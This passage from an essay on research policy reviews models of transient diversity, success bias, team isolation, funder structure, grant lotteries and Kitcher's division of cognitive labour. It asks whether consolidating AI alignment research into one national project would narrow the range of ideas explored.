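Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2024) argue in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* that results like these are all cases of one principle: anything that keeps a group's solutions diverse for longer improves the solution it finally agrees on, but makes the group take longer to get there. They find support for this principle in six families of models, including bandits, NK landscapes and models of evolution.

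Some of the mechanisms look like defects. In one NK simulation, agents made mistakes when they copied, and the final solutions kept improving as the error rate rose to 50%, the highest tested. In another, including risk-takers who changed several decisions at once helped. A team at 000 in the example above could escape that way, because changing any two decisions together takes it to 0.7.

Smaldino and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of these mechanisms don't simply add together. If something else already keeps a group diverse, reducing contact among its members can do harm. They also distinguish between copying a common solution because it is better and giving in to social pressure. In a model by Fazelpour and Steel, pressure to agree with one's neighbours made a community less likely to settle on a good answer.

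The principle rests on assumptions that only partly fit alignment research. The models assume that the problem is hard, which is certainly true of alignment, and that people cooperate and share what they know, which they would do more easily in a single project than in rival companies. But the models also assume that everyone can compare two solutions and agree which is better. Alignment researchers often can't, because nobody can yet test a method on the far more capable systems that will need it.

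### When a good score is misleading

In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) studied what happens when researchers can't tell how good their ideas really are. Their simulated scientists experiment on an artificial world that contains regular patterns surrounded by noise. Each scientist's theory is a small neural network trained on that scientist's data. The scientists exchange data, and those whose theories fit badly are the most likely to copy parts of another scientist's theory.

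Louis and Dubova ran 2,301 simulations, each with 20 to 200 scientists. They varied the strength of success bias, the tendency to copy whoever seems to be doing best. They scored each theory on perceived success, which is how well it fits the data that scientists have collected, and actual success, which is how well it predicts new data from the part of the world it is about. Scientists overestimated their theories even when they never copied, and they did so by more when the world had more variables or when success bias was strong.

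Communities with a stronger success bias had theories that looked better on average (a correlation of 0.17) but were not actually better (−0.05). Their worst quarter of theories tended to be better (0.36) and their best quarter worse (−0.57). The bias also made scientists studying the same things think more alike. The median distance between their predictions was about 5 under strong bias and about 21 under weak bias.

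Even when strongly biased communities were good at recognising the better theories, their best quarter of theories had a median error of about 88, compared with 68 in communities without the bias. Copying a good theory lets weaker scientists catch up with its owner, but it doesn't produce a better theory.

Louis and Dubova then used optimisation to search for the habits that would maximise perceived success. The search led to strong success bias and the most flexible theories, which can easily fit noise. Compared with random settings, these habits ranked at the 81st percentile for perceived success and the 32nd for actual success. A research programme that keeps adjusting to do well on its own tests could gradually develop similar habits.

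Louis and Dubova expect success bias to do the most harm where the outcome depends on the best solution anyone finds, and to suit problems where avoiding failures matters more. Alignment resembles both kinds of problem in some ways. If every developer will eventually adopt the best method available, the quality of that method matters most. But if each developer uses its own method and a single bad one could cause a disaster, it is very valuable to replace the worst methods quickly, and a central programme could do that well.

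The simulations leave out some things that protect real science. Every scientist in a run has the same degree of success bias and can hold only one theory at a time, whereas real researchers differ in that bias and often work on a second idea as well. Louis and Dubova also warn that the results depend heavily on how they built the artificial world.

### Semi-isolated teams in one organisation

In all these models, researchers choose for themselves what to copy. An employer can shape those choices by deciding who works with whom and how quickly newcomers have to adopt the official view.

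James March published the classic model of this in 1991. In his model, an organisation has an official set of beliefs about the world, something like a handbook. Members gradually adopt its beliefs, and the organisation revises it by learning from members whose beliefs are more accurate. If members learn quickly, they soon believe whatever the handbook contains, including its errors, and the organisation has nobody left to learn from. If they learn slowly, the organisation ends up with more accurate beliefs. According to Smaldino and colleagues, a mixture of fast and slow learners did better than either kind alone. A national project that trained all its recruits in one official agenda would resemble March's organisation of fast learners.

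In *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks*, Fang, Lee and Schilling (2006) removed the handbook and let people learn directly from one another. They published a final version in 2010. Their simulated organisation has 280 people in teams of seven, though an appendix lists 1,000 people, and each person starts with six contacts. Everyone holds beliefs about 100 yes-or-no questions, arranged in blocks of five. A block earns five points if all five answers are right and nothing otherwise. In each round, people look at the contacts who score higher than they do and, for each question, have a 30% chance of adopting the majority answer among those contacts.

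Fang and colleagues replaced varying numbers of the links inside teams with random links, most of which ran between teams. They kept the total number of links the same, except in two extra tests, one with complete isolation and one with links between everyone.

| Contact between teams | Long-run result |
|---|---|
| None | Average score close to zero |
| A bare minimum of links | Low, slow and very variable |
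| About 10% random links | Highest, at moderate speed |
| More than 10% random links | Faster, but lower as the share rises |
| Everyone linked to everyone | Average score of about 36.7 out of 100 |

The starting beliefs explain why isolation fails. People begin with a random yes, no or "no opinion" on each question, so each answer has a one-in-three chance of being right and a whole block has a 1-in-243 chance. On average, a team of seven starts with about half a correct block out of twenty. Across 280 people, somebody has the right answers to about 14 of the twenty blocks, but those people are spread across teams that can't learn from each other without some contact. When everyone is in contact, Fang and colleagues found that differences disappear very quickly. The majority's answers can then replace a correct block that only one or two people hold before it has spread.

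People in this model can only recombine beliefs that someone already holds, so an isolated team can make almost no progress and a lost idea rarely comes back. Real teams can come up with new ideas, so the model probably exaggerates the harm from both isolation and early agreement.

A very different model produced a similar result. In *Group problem solving*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2024) divided 96 agents into groups and gave them a bandit problem with success rates of 0.5 and 0.49. After 2,000 rounds, the most accurate communities had four to eight groups of 12 to 24 agents, with about 10% of their links rewired at random. The exact percentage seems to matter little, since Fang and colleagues found good results over a broad range, and Jonard and colleagues found that additional links beyond that point made little difference.

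Jonard and colleagues also tested networks without separate groups and found that fewer links were not always better. In communities of 12 or more, accuracy after 2,000 rounds was highest when about 35% of possible links existed. With 10,000 rounds, the best share of links for the larger communities was closer to 20%. When links were sparse, large communities stayed diverse for so long that the better option didn't reach everyone in time.

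Two networks can have the same average accuracy but very different risks of everyone being wrong. Among 48 agents, a very sparse network and one with 78% of all possible links both left about 80% of agents with the right answer on average. In the sparse network, most agents were right and a minority were wrong in nearly every run, whereas in the dense network all the agents were right in about three-quarters of runs and all were wrong in the rest. A field that may get only one attempt should prefer the sparse network, because some people will almost always have the right answer and be able to argue for it.

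### Dividing an organisation and reuniting it

Separation can help even if it is temporary. In *Temporarily Divide to Conquer*, Siggelkow and Levinthal (2003) simulated a firm searching for a new set of activities after its environment changes. They compared a centralised firm, a firm with two divisions that make decisions independently, and a firm that starts with two such divisions and later reunites them. When the firm's activities depended heavily on one another, the temporarily divided firm performed best in the long run, and neither of the other two did well.

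The three-decision example shows how splitting an organisation into divisions can help. A centralised organisation at 000 rejects every single change, because each lowers the total from 0.6 to 0.5. But if one division controls the first decision and cares only about its own contribution, it will change that decision to yes, because its contribution rises from 0.5 to 0.8 even though the other division's contributions fall. This leaves the organisation worse off at 100, but no longer stuck at the local optimum. The other division can then change its two decisions and reach 111.

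Divisions that ignore each other can just as easily spoil a good arrangement, so the firm eventually has to reunite them and then judge each change by its effect on the whole. Rivkin and Siggelkow (2006) likewise say that an organisation must balance encouraging a broad search at first with holding on to a good set of choices once it has found one.

Siggelkow and Levinthal's divisions each handle part of one problem, whereas Fang and colleagues' teams all work on the whole problem in parallel. An alignment project could divide the work, with one team building tools for reading a model's internals and another training models to be readable, or it could have several teams each attempt a complete method for catching deception. Parallel teams protect better against a wrong choice of overall approach, since no team depends on another's choices, but they duplicate work.

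A single national project could employ every alignment researcher in the country and still explore a wide range of ideas if it kept perhaps half a dozen groups mostly apart and let some people move or talk between them. Technology companies already do something like this when they isolate a research group from the rest of the firm.

Keeping the teams apart is the hard part. Fang and colleagues note that teams developing new products can come under pressure to conform to the organisation's existing practices. In an alignment project, there would often be a good argument for conforming, because when one team is ahead, the others improve their results by switching to its approach, just as the team at 100 gains 0.1 by copying 000. Hastings-Woodhouse's condition for merging teams, that one direction looks particularly promising, would be met at the same point.

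A better time to merge is when the teams have stopped making progress on their own. Fang and colleagues say that in their best-performing organisations, each group improves its own solution until progress slows, then looks for ways to combine it with what other groups have found. Project leaders could write that condition into the plan before anyone knows which team will be ahead. But they would have to keep paying for teams that seem to be losing, whereas independent institutes with their own funding don't need anyone's permission to stay separate.

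## How the number of independent funders affects unusual ideas

In the models so far, researchers can try any method. Real researchers usually need money first, so a funder can stop an idea from being explored before anyone has run an experiment. Consolidation would leave fewer funders, which could narrow the range of ideas even if researchers kept sharing results as they do now.

### Approval by any one funder or by all of them

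Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, worked out how the arrangement of decision-makers affects which projects go ahead. They published the final version in 1986. They compare a polyarchy, in which any one of several deciders can approve a project, with a hierarchy, in which a project has to pass every decider in a chain. All the deciders sometimes make mistakes. If there are two of them and each approves a given project with probability p, the project's chances are:

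polyarchy: p + (1 − p) × p = p(2 − p)

hierarchy: p × p = p²

Suppose two evaluators each independently approve a project with probability p. The project is more likely to be funded in a polyarchy, where either evaluator can approve it, than in a hierarchy, where both must. The difference is 2p(1 − p), whether the project is good or bad. A polyarchy therefore funds more bad projects but rejects fewer good ones.

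The same arithmetic works for five funders who each have a 20% chance of accepting a good but unusual idea and a 5% chance of accepting a bad one. The chance that all five reject the good idea is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so it has a 67% chance of getting money from at least one. The table also includes majority voting because *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) added committees as a third form.

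| Who must approve | Good, unusual idea | Bad idea |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 20% | 5% |
| Any one of five independent funders | 67% | 23% |
| Both funders in a chain of two | 4% | 0.25% |
| At least three members of a committee of five | 5.8% | 0.1% |

Merging the five funders into one committee would take away the idea's extra chances at funding. If the members kept their old standards, the committee would also be less likely to fund the idea than any one of them alone.

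The value of the extra chances depends on how much a good project gains and a bad one loses. Out of 100 proposals, 10 of which are good, one funder would approve on average 2 good and 4.5 bad. Five funders would approve 6.7 good and 20.4 bad. That is about 3.4 more bad projects for each extra good one, so five funders are better if a good project gains more than 3.4 times what a bad one loses. In alignment research, a failed project usually costs only its budget, while a method that works could help every developer. Having five funders is harder to justify if a bad idea can do damage, for example by leading a company to believe that an unsafe model is safe.

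Funders may also change their standards. Sah and Stiglitz show that deciders who can each approve a project alone (a polyarchy) set a higher bar than those in a chain, because nobody will check their decision and some of the proposals they see have already been rejected elsewhere. A polyarchy may therefore not approve more good projects than a chain. In an example where the gain from a good project equalled the loss from a bad one and deciders chose their own bar, the polyarchy did better when fewer than half the projects were good, which Sah and Stiglitz think is usual.

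If the total budget is fixed, adding funders means that each must set a higher bar. Suppose each funder scores every proposal with random, normally distributed error and funds those that score above its bar. In the example of 100 proposals, one funder makes 6.5 grants on average, 2 of them to good ideas. If five funders raise their bars until they make 6.5 grants between them, about 2.6 go to good ideas. If a single funder instead collects five independent scores for each proposal and makes the same number of grants to those with the highest average scores, about 4.3 go to good ideas.

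If reviewers disagree only because of random error, one funder that pays for more reviews will choose better than five funders that each rely on a single review. The case for separate funders therefore depends on other kinds of disagreement. Some reviewers may see value in an idea that most of their colleagues will always dislike, and averaging the reviews would hide their support.

### When five funders count as fewer

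These formulas assume that the funders judge independently. A 20% acceptance rate could mean that each funder has a one-in-five chance of liking any particular good idea, but it could also mean that all the funders like the same fifth of good ideas and reject the rest. In that case, five funders approve the same ideas as one would, so adding funders doesn't help the ideas they reject.

Most real groups of funders are probably in between. If all five follow the same adviser half the time and judge separately the other half, a good idea's chance of being funded is the average of 20% and 67%, or about 44%, the same as with 2.6 independent funders. If they follow the adviser four times out of five, the chance is 29%, the same as with fewer than 1.6 independent funders.

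Funders can lose their independence just by telling one another their decisions. Sah and Stiglitz consider firms that label the projects they have rejected, so that the next firm can judge those more strictly. This helps to weed out bad projects, but after one rejection, every later funder would also judge a good but unpopular idea more strictly. The people in the marble example had the same problem when they heard one another's verdicts without seeing the marbles.

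### How review panels treat novelty

If most reviewers share a dislike of unusual ideas, adding more reviews or more funders of the same kind won't help those ideas much. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested for such a bias in a real grant competition at an American medical school. They recruited 142 researchers to evaluate 150 short proposals about a hormone-related disease. Each evaluator scored 15 randomly chosen proposals without knowing who had written them, for a total of 2,130 scores.

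Boudreau and colleagues found that some novelty helped a proposal, but highly novel proposals got lower scores. Evaluators also scored the proposals closest to their own expertise about 1.1 points lower on a ten-point scale than the most distant ones, which suggests that they weren't simply favouring their own fields. The effect of novelty was of similar size. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts notice more faults in work they know well and misjudge work outside the established way of thinking.

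The researchers could randomise who read a proposal but not how novel it was, so they can't rule out that very novel proposals are worse on average. Even if they are, a funder looking for a breakthrough might still want to fund some of them, since a group of projects with a lower average can include the best one.

Reviewers also disagree a lot. *Silicon Reviewers* (Renganathan, Mumtaz and Nagaraj, 2026) puts agreement between reviewers at a kappa of about 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and says a quarter of funding decisions would reverse with different reviewers. The paper gives these figures as background to a proposal for simulating panels with AI, and did not measure them. If two reviewers each approve 20% of proposals, a kappa of 0.17 means a proposal approved by one has about a 34% chance of approval by the other, compared with 20% if their choices were unrelated.

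In an Australian study, Graves and colleagues resampled the reviewers' scores to create 1,000 hypothetical panel judgements for each proposal. *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution Than Baseline Funding?* (Sakamoto, 2023) reports that only 255 of the 620 funded proposals won money every time. The other 59% owed their grants partly to which reviewers they were assigned.

Agreement can be somewhat higher in other settings. According to *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026), after astronomers on review panels had discussed proposals for time on the ALMA telescope, two of them ranked a pair of proposals in the same order 63% to 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Low agreement also doesn't always mean that reviewers are guessing. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites work by Erosheva and colleagues showing that measured reliability tends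 towards zero when all the proposals are of similar quality, as they are after a first cut.

*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between reviewers to their caring about different aspects of a proposal. An unusual idea rejected by one funder therefore has a second chance with another whose reviewers have different priorities. But agreement statistics can't show whether reviewers share a prejudice. As *Decision System Engineering* (2026) points out, a comparison of two panels counts whatever they have in common as agreement, so a shared dislike of novelty would make them look more reliable.

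### A central funder on a simulated landscape

Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* simulates a field in which one body makes all the grants and can't judge very unfamiliar proposals. The possible projects form a square grid, with similar projects next to each other. Each project's height represents its significance, meaning how much it would contribute if someone completed it. Every run has a new landscape, with hills of random size placed at random locations, one for every 100 projects. There is one scientist for every 200 projects, so a grid of 100 by 100 has 100 hills and 50 scientists.

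The simulation then repeats these steps for 50 years:

1. Each funded scientist works on one project for two to seven years, then adds its significance to the field's total.
2. The scientist applies to continue with the most significant project among the current square and its eight neighbours. New applicants propose projects at random places on the grid.
3. The funder chooses from both groups, and about one in five applicants succeeds. Those who fail leave the field.

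Avin compared five ways of choosing projects. Under simulated peer review, the funder rejects any project more than two squares from every past and present project, then picks the most significant of the rest. This is generous to peer review, because the funder judges every familiar project perfectly. Under a lottery, the funder draws applicants at random. Under "triage", it awards half the grants by peer review and draws the other half from projects too unfamiliar for it to judge. The fourth rule, used as a benchmark, has an ideal funder that can see the whole landscape, and the fifth renews everyone's grant.

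Success is the total significance of all projects completed in 50 years, averaged over five runs. Once a project is completed, its significance drops to zero, since nobody gains much from making the same discovery twice. In the fuller version, a major discovery (one at 70% or more of the maximum height) also lowers the significance of similar projects and adds a new hill at a random location.

On grids of 100 by 100 or larger, the lottery did much better than peer review. On large grids in the fuller version, the lottery and triage did about as well as the ideal funder. Peer review's one advantage was a better guarantee against very poor individual projects, but this advantage mostly disappeared in the fuller version.

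At the start of a run, a limit of two squares lets the funder judge 21 projects around each scientist. With one scientist for every 200 projects, that covers at most about a tenth of the grid. Under peer review, the funder therefore rejects roughly nine out of ten newcomers without considering their merits, and keeps paying for work on hills that scientists are using up. A lottery wastes grants on flat ground but regularly puts someone on a hill that nobody knew about.

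Avin argues that size has an effect because explorers matter more when each scientist has more ground to cover. That doesn't fully fit the set-up, because Avin added scientists in proportion to the grid's size. Differences in the total grow with the size of the field, so with only five runs for each rule, chance could have hidden the gap on small grids.

The result also depends on how far the funder can see. On Avin's grid of 150 by 150 squares, the lottery beat peer review when the funder could see two or three squares away. At four or five squares, triage still had an edge over peer review. Avin defends the short range with data from Boudreau and colleagues, in which proposals scored highest when about half of their key terms were new, and scores fell steeply once more than 70% were. Avin estimates that a project three squares away would share at most a quarter of its content with earlier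 work, so real reviewers would almost never fund it.

### Equal shares instead of a lottery

Sakamoto objects that much of the variety in Avin's lottery comes from newcomers, who arrive with random ideas and replace everyone who loses a draw. In reality, most new scientists train in an existing laboratory and start with its ideas. Sakamoto also points out that baseline funding, which gives everyone a small, equal share, is an older way to support unfashionable work.

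Sakamoto's model has 20 scientists on a grid of about 10,000 projects. Part of the budget goes to the five who achieved most in the previous round. The rest goes either to five lottery winners or to all 20 equally. A scientist who does no research for two rounds in a row leaves and is replaced. With probability q, the replacement comes from another field and starts at a random place. Otherwise, the replacement starts at the same place as an existing scientist.

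When every newcomer came from another field, as in Avin's model, distributing the non-competitive money by lottery or in equal shares made little difference, and the best plan was to award 60% to 80% of the budget by competition. When no newcomers came from other fields, equal shares did clearly better than a lottery, except over very short periods, and the best plan in the long run was to award only 20% to 40% by competition. Equal shares kept a clear advantage as long as fewer than 20% of newcomers came from other fields. Above that, the two methods did about equally well.

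Equal shares help because they let people stay in the field long enough to make progress. In a field that awards 40% of its budget by competition, Sakamoto's formula predicts that a scientist who never wins the competition will leave after about 3 rounds under the lottery and about 25 with equal shares. A national programme that hired mostly from today's AI laboratories would resemble the closed field, so steady support for people with unpopular ideas might help it more than occasional large prizes. However, Sakamoto's model assumes that half the money always buys half the research. An equal share too small to pay for any experiments on a large model would buy much less research than this assumes.

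Bedessem (2019), in *Should we fund research randomly?*, writes that real funding systems are so complex and varied that it is hard to draw general conclusions about how the choice of funding scheme affects knowledge. This remark is about studies of actual funding systems, but it applies at least as strongly to simulations with one funder and one kind of grant.

Bedessem mainly objects that lotteries treat projects as more isolated than they are. Experiments, techniques and theories from different fields depend on one another, and these connections make a project interesting. In 1941, for example, Beadle and Tatum studied how genes relate to enzymes by growing mould without certain nutrients. They chose vitamins that mattered to food companies, so their work was useful to two communities. If most projects have connections like this, someone can usually judge their value, and truly unfamiliar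 projects are rarer than Avin assumes. But that person may not sit on the central panel, and Bedessem favours decentralising the selection of projects over lotteries and ordinary peer review.

### What a single funder could do

A single funder can copy some of the effects of having many. The mildest reform is a partial lottery, which the economist Elise Brezis proposed in 2007. The funder accepts the proposals that all reviewers like, rejects those that none of them like, and draws lots for the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council began funding some projects by lottery in 2013, and the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany has also used lotteries. Nintil's *Fund people, not projects IV* reports that reviewers predict later impact substantially better than chance, which is a reason to keep them involved.

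Brezis's lottery helps ideas that divide reviewers, but not ideas that they all reject. Avin's triage helps both, because it draws lots among the proposals that reviewers are least able to judge. A funder using it would need a basic check to exclude nonsense, and would have to defend spending public money on projects that no expert had recommended.

A funder could also reserve part of its budget for risky work. Avin notes that some agencies already do this, but often still choose the risky projects by peer review, with different instructions for the reviewers. If the same reviewers still mark down very unfamiliar ideas, the reserved money will go to the safest of the proposals submitted as risky.

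Another option is a "golden ticket", which lets a single reviewer approve a proposal over the others' objections. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) argues for spending the money on the proposals that just missed the cut instead. It also cites a finding that discussion makes reviewers on the same panel agree more but makes separate panels agree less, which is encouraging for a funder with several panels.

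A national alignment programme could therefore set up five panels, give each its own budget and let each approve projects alone. If the panels judged independently, an idea with a 20% chance of approval from each would again have a 67% chance of approval from at least one. The panels would need to keep their rejections private and be free to fund work outside any official agenda. Five panels confined to a list like AI Forge's 15 research challenges would all reject ideas that weren't on it.

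The programme's director would probably appoint all five panels, and might choose people with similar tastes. Sah and Stiglitz note that an organisation's structure influences whom it chooses to make decisions. Universities, foreign governments or private donors could appoint some of the panels instead. Multi-year budgets would make it harder for the director to close a panel whose choices looked foolish in the first year.

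## Whether a planner or competition spreads researchers more widely

Even a field with many funders can end up with one approach if every researcher picks the method that looks best. A planner could assign some of them to other methods, while separate groups have no easy way of agreeing who should take the less promising work. This is the strongest argument that consolidation could increase diversity. The main reply is that competition already spreads researchers out, because each person gets a smaller share of the credit when many work on the same method.

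*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) describes a community of chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or guess at the structure by building toy models. Everyone agrees that X-rays give an individual the better chance, so every chemist uses them. In this case only model-building would have worked, so the chemists have not found the structure. Each chemist chose sensibly, but a planner in charge of the whole field would have told some of them to build models.

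### The best split of forty researchers

Kitcher gives each method a curve showing how its chance of success rises with the number of people working on it. In one version, the chance is p(1 − e^(−kn)), so each additional person raises it by less than the one before. Here n is the number of people, p is the limit the chance approaches as n grows, and k is how quickly it gets there.

Suppose 40 researchers can choose between method A, with a ceiling of 0.6, and method B, with a ceiling of 0.3. For both, k is 1/10. Only one of the methods can succeed, an assumption that Kitcher also makes to keep the algebra simple. With n people on A and m on B, the chance that the field succeeds is:

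0.6(1 − e^(−n/10)) + 0.3(1 − e^(−m/10))

| People on A | People on B | Chance that A succeeds | Chance that B succeeds | Chance that the field succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0.589 | 0 | 0.589 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.570 | 0.190 | 0.760 |
| 23 | 17 | 0.540 | 0.245 | 0.785 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.519 | 0.259 | 0.778 |
| 17 | 23 | 0.490 | 0.270 | 0.760 |

The fortieth person on A adds about a tenth of a percentage point to the field's chance of success, while the first person on B adds 2.9 points. A planner should keep moving people from A to B until one more person would add the same amount on either method. With N researchers in total, Kitcher's formula for the number on A at that point is n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k. Here n is 23.5, so the best split is about 23 people on A and 17 on B.

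With these curves, a field of seven or fewer researchers should work entirely on A, and an eighth researcher should start on B.

### What competition for credit achieves

Kitcher then imagines chemists who care only about winning a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone using it is equally likely to win, so a researcher's chance of winning is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it.

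With all 40 researchers on A, each has a 1.5% chance. The first to switch to B would have a 2.9% chance, so researchers keep switching until 30 are on A and 10 are on B. Everyone then has a chance of about 1.9%, and nobody would gain by moving. The field's chance of success is now 0.760. Selfish competition alone has achieved 87% of the improvement that a perfect planner could make.

Competition still leaves too many people on method A. The thirtieth person there has a 1.9% chance of the prize but raises the field's chance of success by only 0.3 percentage points. Most of that person's expected credit would otherwise have gone to colleagues on the same method. An eleventh person on method B would raise the field's chance by just over one percentage point.

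Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, used this kind of reasoning to explain the priority rule, the custom that whoever makes a discovery first gets the credit and anyone who was about to make it gets little or nothing. Strevens argues that the rule looks harsh but allocates researchers efficiently when a second success would add little to the first.

Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, describe Marge, the alternative that Strevens compares with the priority rule. Marge rewards researchers according to how much they raise their own project's chance of success. In the example above, it would produce the best split. But if both methods could succeed, independently of each other, and one success is enough, the best split is 26 to 14, because a success by B adds nothing if A has also succeeded. Marge doesn't account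 for this overlap and still puts 17 people on B. The priority rule gives a smaller reward for work that is likely to come second, so it draws more people to A. With these curves the difference is small, since the field's chance of success is 65.6% at the best split and 65.3% under Marge.

A second success can still be useful after the first. Strevens's *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013) gives the example of two cures for one disease that help partly different patients. Two alignment methods that catch different failures are a similar case, and under the priority rule too few people would work on the second method.

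### When nobody wants to go first

Competition does much worse if a method needs a critical mass of people. Kitcher's second kind of curve rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Suppose A and B keep their ceilings of 0.6 and 0.3, and each needs 12 people to reach its ceiling. With fewer than 12, the chance of success is:

p × (3(n/12)² − 2(n/12)³)

A planner could put at least 12 researchers on each method and give the field a 90% chance of success. But if all 40 researchers start on method A, the field's chance is 60% and each researcher has a 1.5% chance of winning the prize. Anyone who switches to method B alone has only a 0.6% chance of winning it, so nobody switches.

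Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory whose director can move the whole staff to another method. In this example, three people who move together each have a nearly 1.6% chance, slightly better than if they stayed. A fourth person would then have a 1.9% chance on B, and others would follow until the split was 27 to 13. Both methods would then have enough people, and the field would reach 0.9.

This supports medium-sized institutes as well as a national project, because someone needs authority over only three of the forty researchers. But the group that has to move grows with the size of the field. If there were 400 researchers and each method needed 120, 29 people would have to move together to make the change worthwhile, and few independent alignment groups could commit that many to an unpopular idea.

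### What researchers know about one another

Prize-seekers can divide themselves well only if they know how many people are working on each method and how likely it is to succeed. Muldoon and Weisberg tested what happens when they lack this information. They placed 500 simulated scientists at random on a grid and paid them under the Marge scheme for working on either of two projects, one of which needed more people. When all the scientists could see one another's choices, most worked on the harder project, which was the best arrangement.

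Muldoon and Weisberg then shortened the distance the scientists could see. When each saw roughly the nearest third of the field, most chose the easier project. When each saw less than about an eighth, nobody worked on the harder one. The scientists didn't know how crowded the easier project was, so they overestimated how much they would add to it.

Disagreement about how difficult the projects were also led some scientists to choose the wrong one. In most of the tests, between 1% and 12% of them worked on the easier project when they should have been on the harder one. With only 50 scientists, the error went the other way. When the scientists also had a very limited view of one another, disagreement improved how they were divided between the projects, because some underestimated the difficulty of the harder project and took on work that others were neglecting.

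The managers of a central programme would know what their own staff were doing, which would prevent the first kind of mistake. A public register of alignment projects could also prevent it without a merger, if companies reported their work honestly.

Credit may also fail to reach the people who earned it. In Rubin and Schneider's model in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (2021), news of a discovery spreads through a network of 100 scientists, and news from well-connected scientists travels faster. One group of scientists entered the field before the other. When a member of each group made the same discovery at the same time, the member of the earlier group got the credit 42% of the time, the member of the later group got it 17% of the time, and the rest were ties.

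Rubin and Schneider started this community at its best division, with 70 people in one research programme and 30 in the other. Newcomers then chose a programme partly by how likely people like themselves were to get credit there, and the community soon moved away from the best division. Rubin and Schneider note that less established researchers may prefer a less promising programme where they are more likely to get credit, so competition can also send too many people to the weaker programme.

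### When the rewards favour one method

So far, the reward for success has been the same for both methods. In the example with 30 people on A and 10 on B, suppose that success with A becomes worth twice as much to the people who achieve it, perhaps because it also improves a product or is easier to publish. Everyone then works on A. Each of the 40 people has an expected reward equivalent to a 2.9% chance of the original prize, slightly more than the first person to switch to B would get. The field's chance of success falls back to 0.589.

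The planner's advantage is now almost 20 percentage points, up from 2.5 when the rewards were equal. The argument for a planner is therefore much stronger if commercial pressure already steers alignment teams. A funder could also correct the imbalance without employing anyone, by offering a larger prize for B.

The priority rule creates its own imbalance by rewarding novelty. *Novelty vs. Replicability* (Romero, 2017) objects that scientists earn credit when they publish, before anyone has repeated the experiment. In a large test of psychology papers, only about 39% of published findings held up. The biotechnology company Amgen could reproduce only 11% of 53 landmark cancer papers, and other scientists had cited the papers it couldn't reproduce about as often as the ones it could. A false success with A could persuade researchers to leave B, and the priority rule offers little reward for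 checking it. A planner could pay a second team to repeat the work before anyone switched.

Strevens also thinks the rule can fail. *Herding and the quest for credit* examines several ways one research programme can end up with far more people than it should have. It compares these outcomes with the choices of an imaginary Superintendent, who allocates scientists according to a best guess at the success curves. Strevens calls the US National Science Foundation's power to direct researchers "minuscule" by comparison. A national alignment project that employed most of the field would come much closer to the Superintendent's power.

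### What a planner would have to get right

A planner needs some idea of the success curves, but Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that these exist in the way the models suggest. A method either rests on sound assumptions or it doesn't. Chemists who believed in phlogiston, for example, had no chance of discovering the real principles of chemical reactions, however many of them tried. A probability of success like 0.3 can only be a guess about something nobody knows yet, and different people will guess different numbers.

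Kitcher replies that rough judgements are enough to start from, since scientists already have a sense of when a method has too many people, or too few to make progress. The table of forty researchers supports this. An even split gives the field a 0.778 chance of success, close to the best possible. A planner who swaps the two ceilings by mistake, and so puts 17 people on A and 23 on B, still achieves 0.760, the same as prize-seekers who know both curves exactly.

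Writing off a method lowers the field's chance of success much more than underestimating it does. A planner who thought B's ceiling was 0.03 instead of 0.3 would give it only five people, and the field's chance of success would fall to 0.70. A planner who thought B was hopeless would give it nobody, and the chance would fall back to 0.589. A planner can also spread people too thinly. If every method needs 12 people to reach its ceiling, dividing 40 researchers among ten methods gives each only about a quarter of its full chance.

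Even a planner who finds the best split may have trouble keeping to it. With 23 people on A and 17 on B, A's chance of success works out to about 2.3 percentage points per person and B's to 1.4. An auditor might reasonably ask why the project keeps so many people on the less productive team. Moving staff until the two averages matched would bring the split to 30 to 10, the same as under competition. The averages are a poor guide because they include the early recruits to A, who added far more than another recruit would now. B will also fail about three times in four, so people who defended keeping staff on it will usually seem to have been wrong.

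The employer must also be careful about whom it promotes. In Kitcher's model, researchers spread out because a shared prize makes a method less attractive as it gets more crowded. If the employer instead promotes everyone on the winning team, crowding doesn't reduce anyone's reward. At the best split, a person on A has a 54% chance of promotion and a person on B about 25%, so everyone on B has a reason to ask for a transfer. To keep them on B, the employer would have to make B's reward about 2.2 times as large or promise that nobody's career will depend on which method wins.

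Kitcher's models therefore don't imply that central control is the natural alternative to a free market in ideas. Viola (2015) argues in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* that a good division depends on institutions inside and outside science as well as on an invisible hand. Prizes, laboratories and funders can all change what researchers work on without bringing them under a single employer.

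### Which ways of keeping diversity are worth using

Wu and O'Connor compare mechanisms that, in models, keep a community's approaches diverse, and ask which ones people should use in practice. They start from the best strategy for a single person facing a bandit problem, which is roughly to use the most promising option most of the time and try the others occasionally. A perfectly coordinated community could do the same by having a few laboratories always work on less promising options and report their results to everyone else, even if all its members agreed on which option was best.

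| Way of keeping diversity | Wu and O'Connor's view | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Funders support some less promising work | In favour | Comes closest to the best individual strategy |
| A more diverse membership, with more attention to marginalised researchers | In favour | Brings in new hypotheses and has little risk |
| Companies have to share their research | In favour | Everyone benefits from what companies learn |
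| Scientists communicate less | Mostly against | Hard to arrange, slow, and may cause lasting disagreement |
| Scientists become more stubborn or biased | Against encouraging it | May split a field and damage public trust; hard to control |
| Groups distrust one another | Against encouraging it | Too much distrust harms learning |
| Scientists ignore marginalised colleagues | Against | Unjust, and the people ignored may lose credit for their work |

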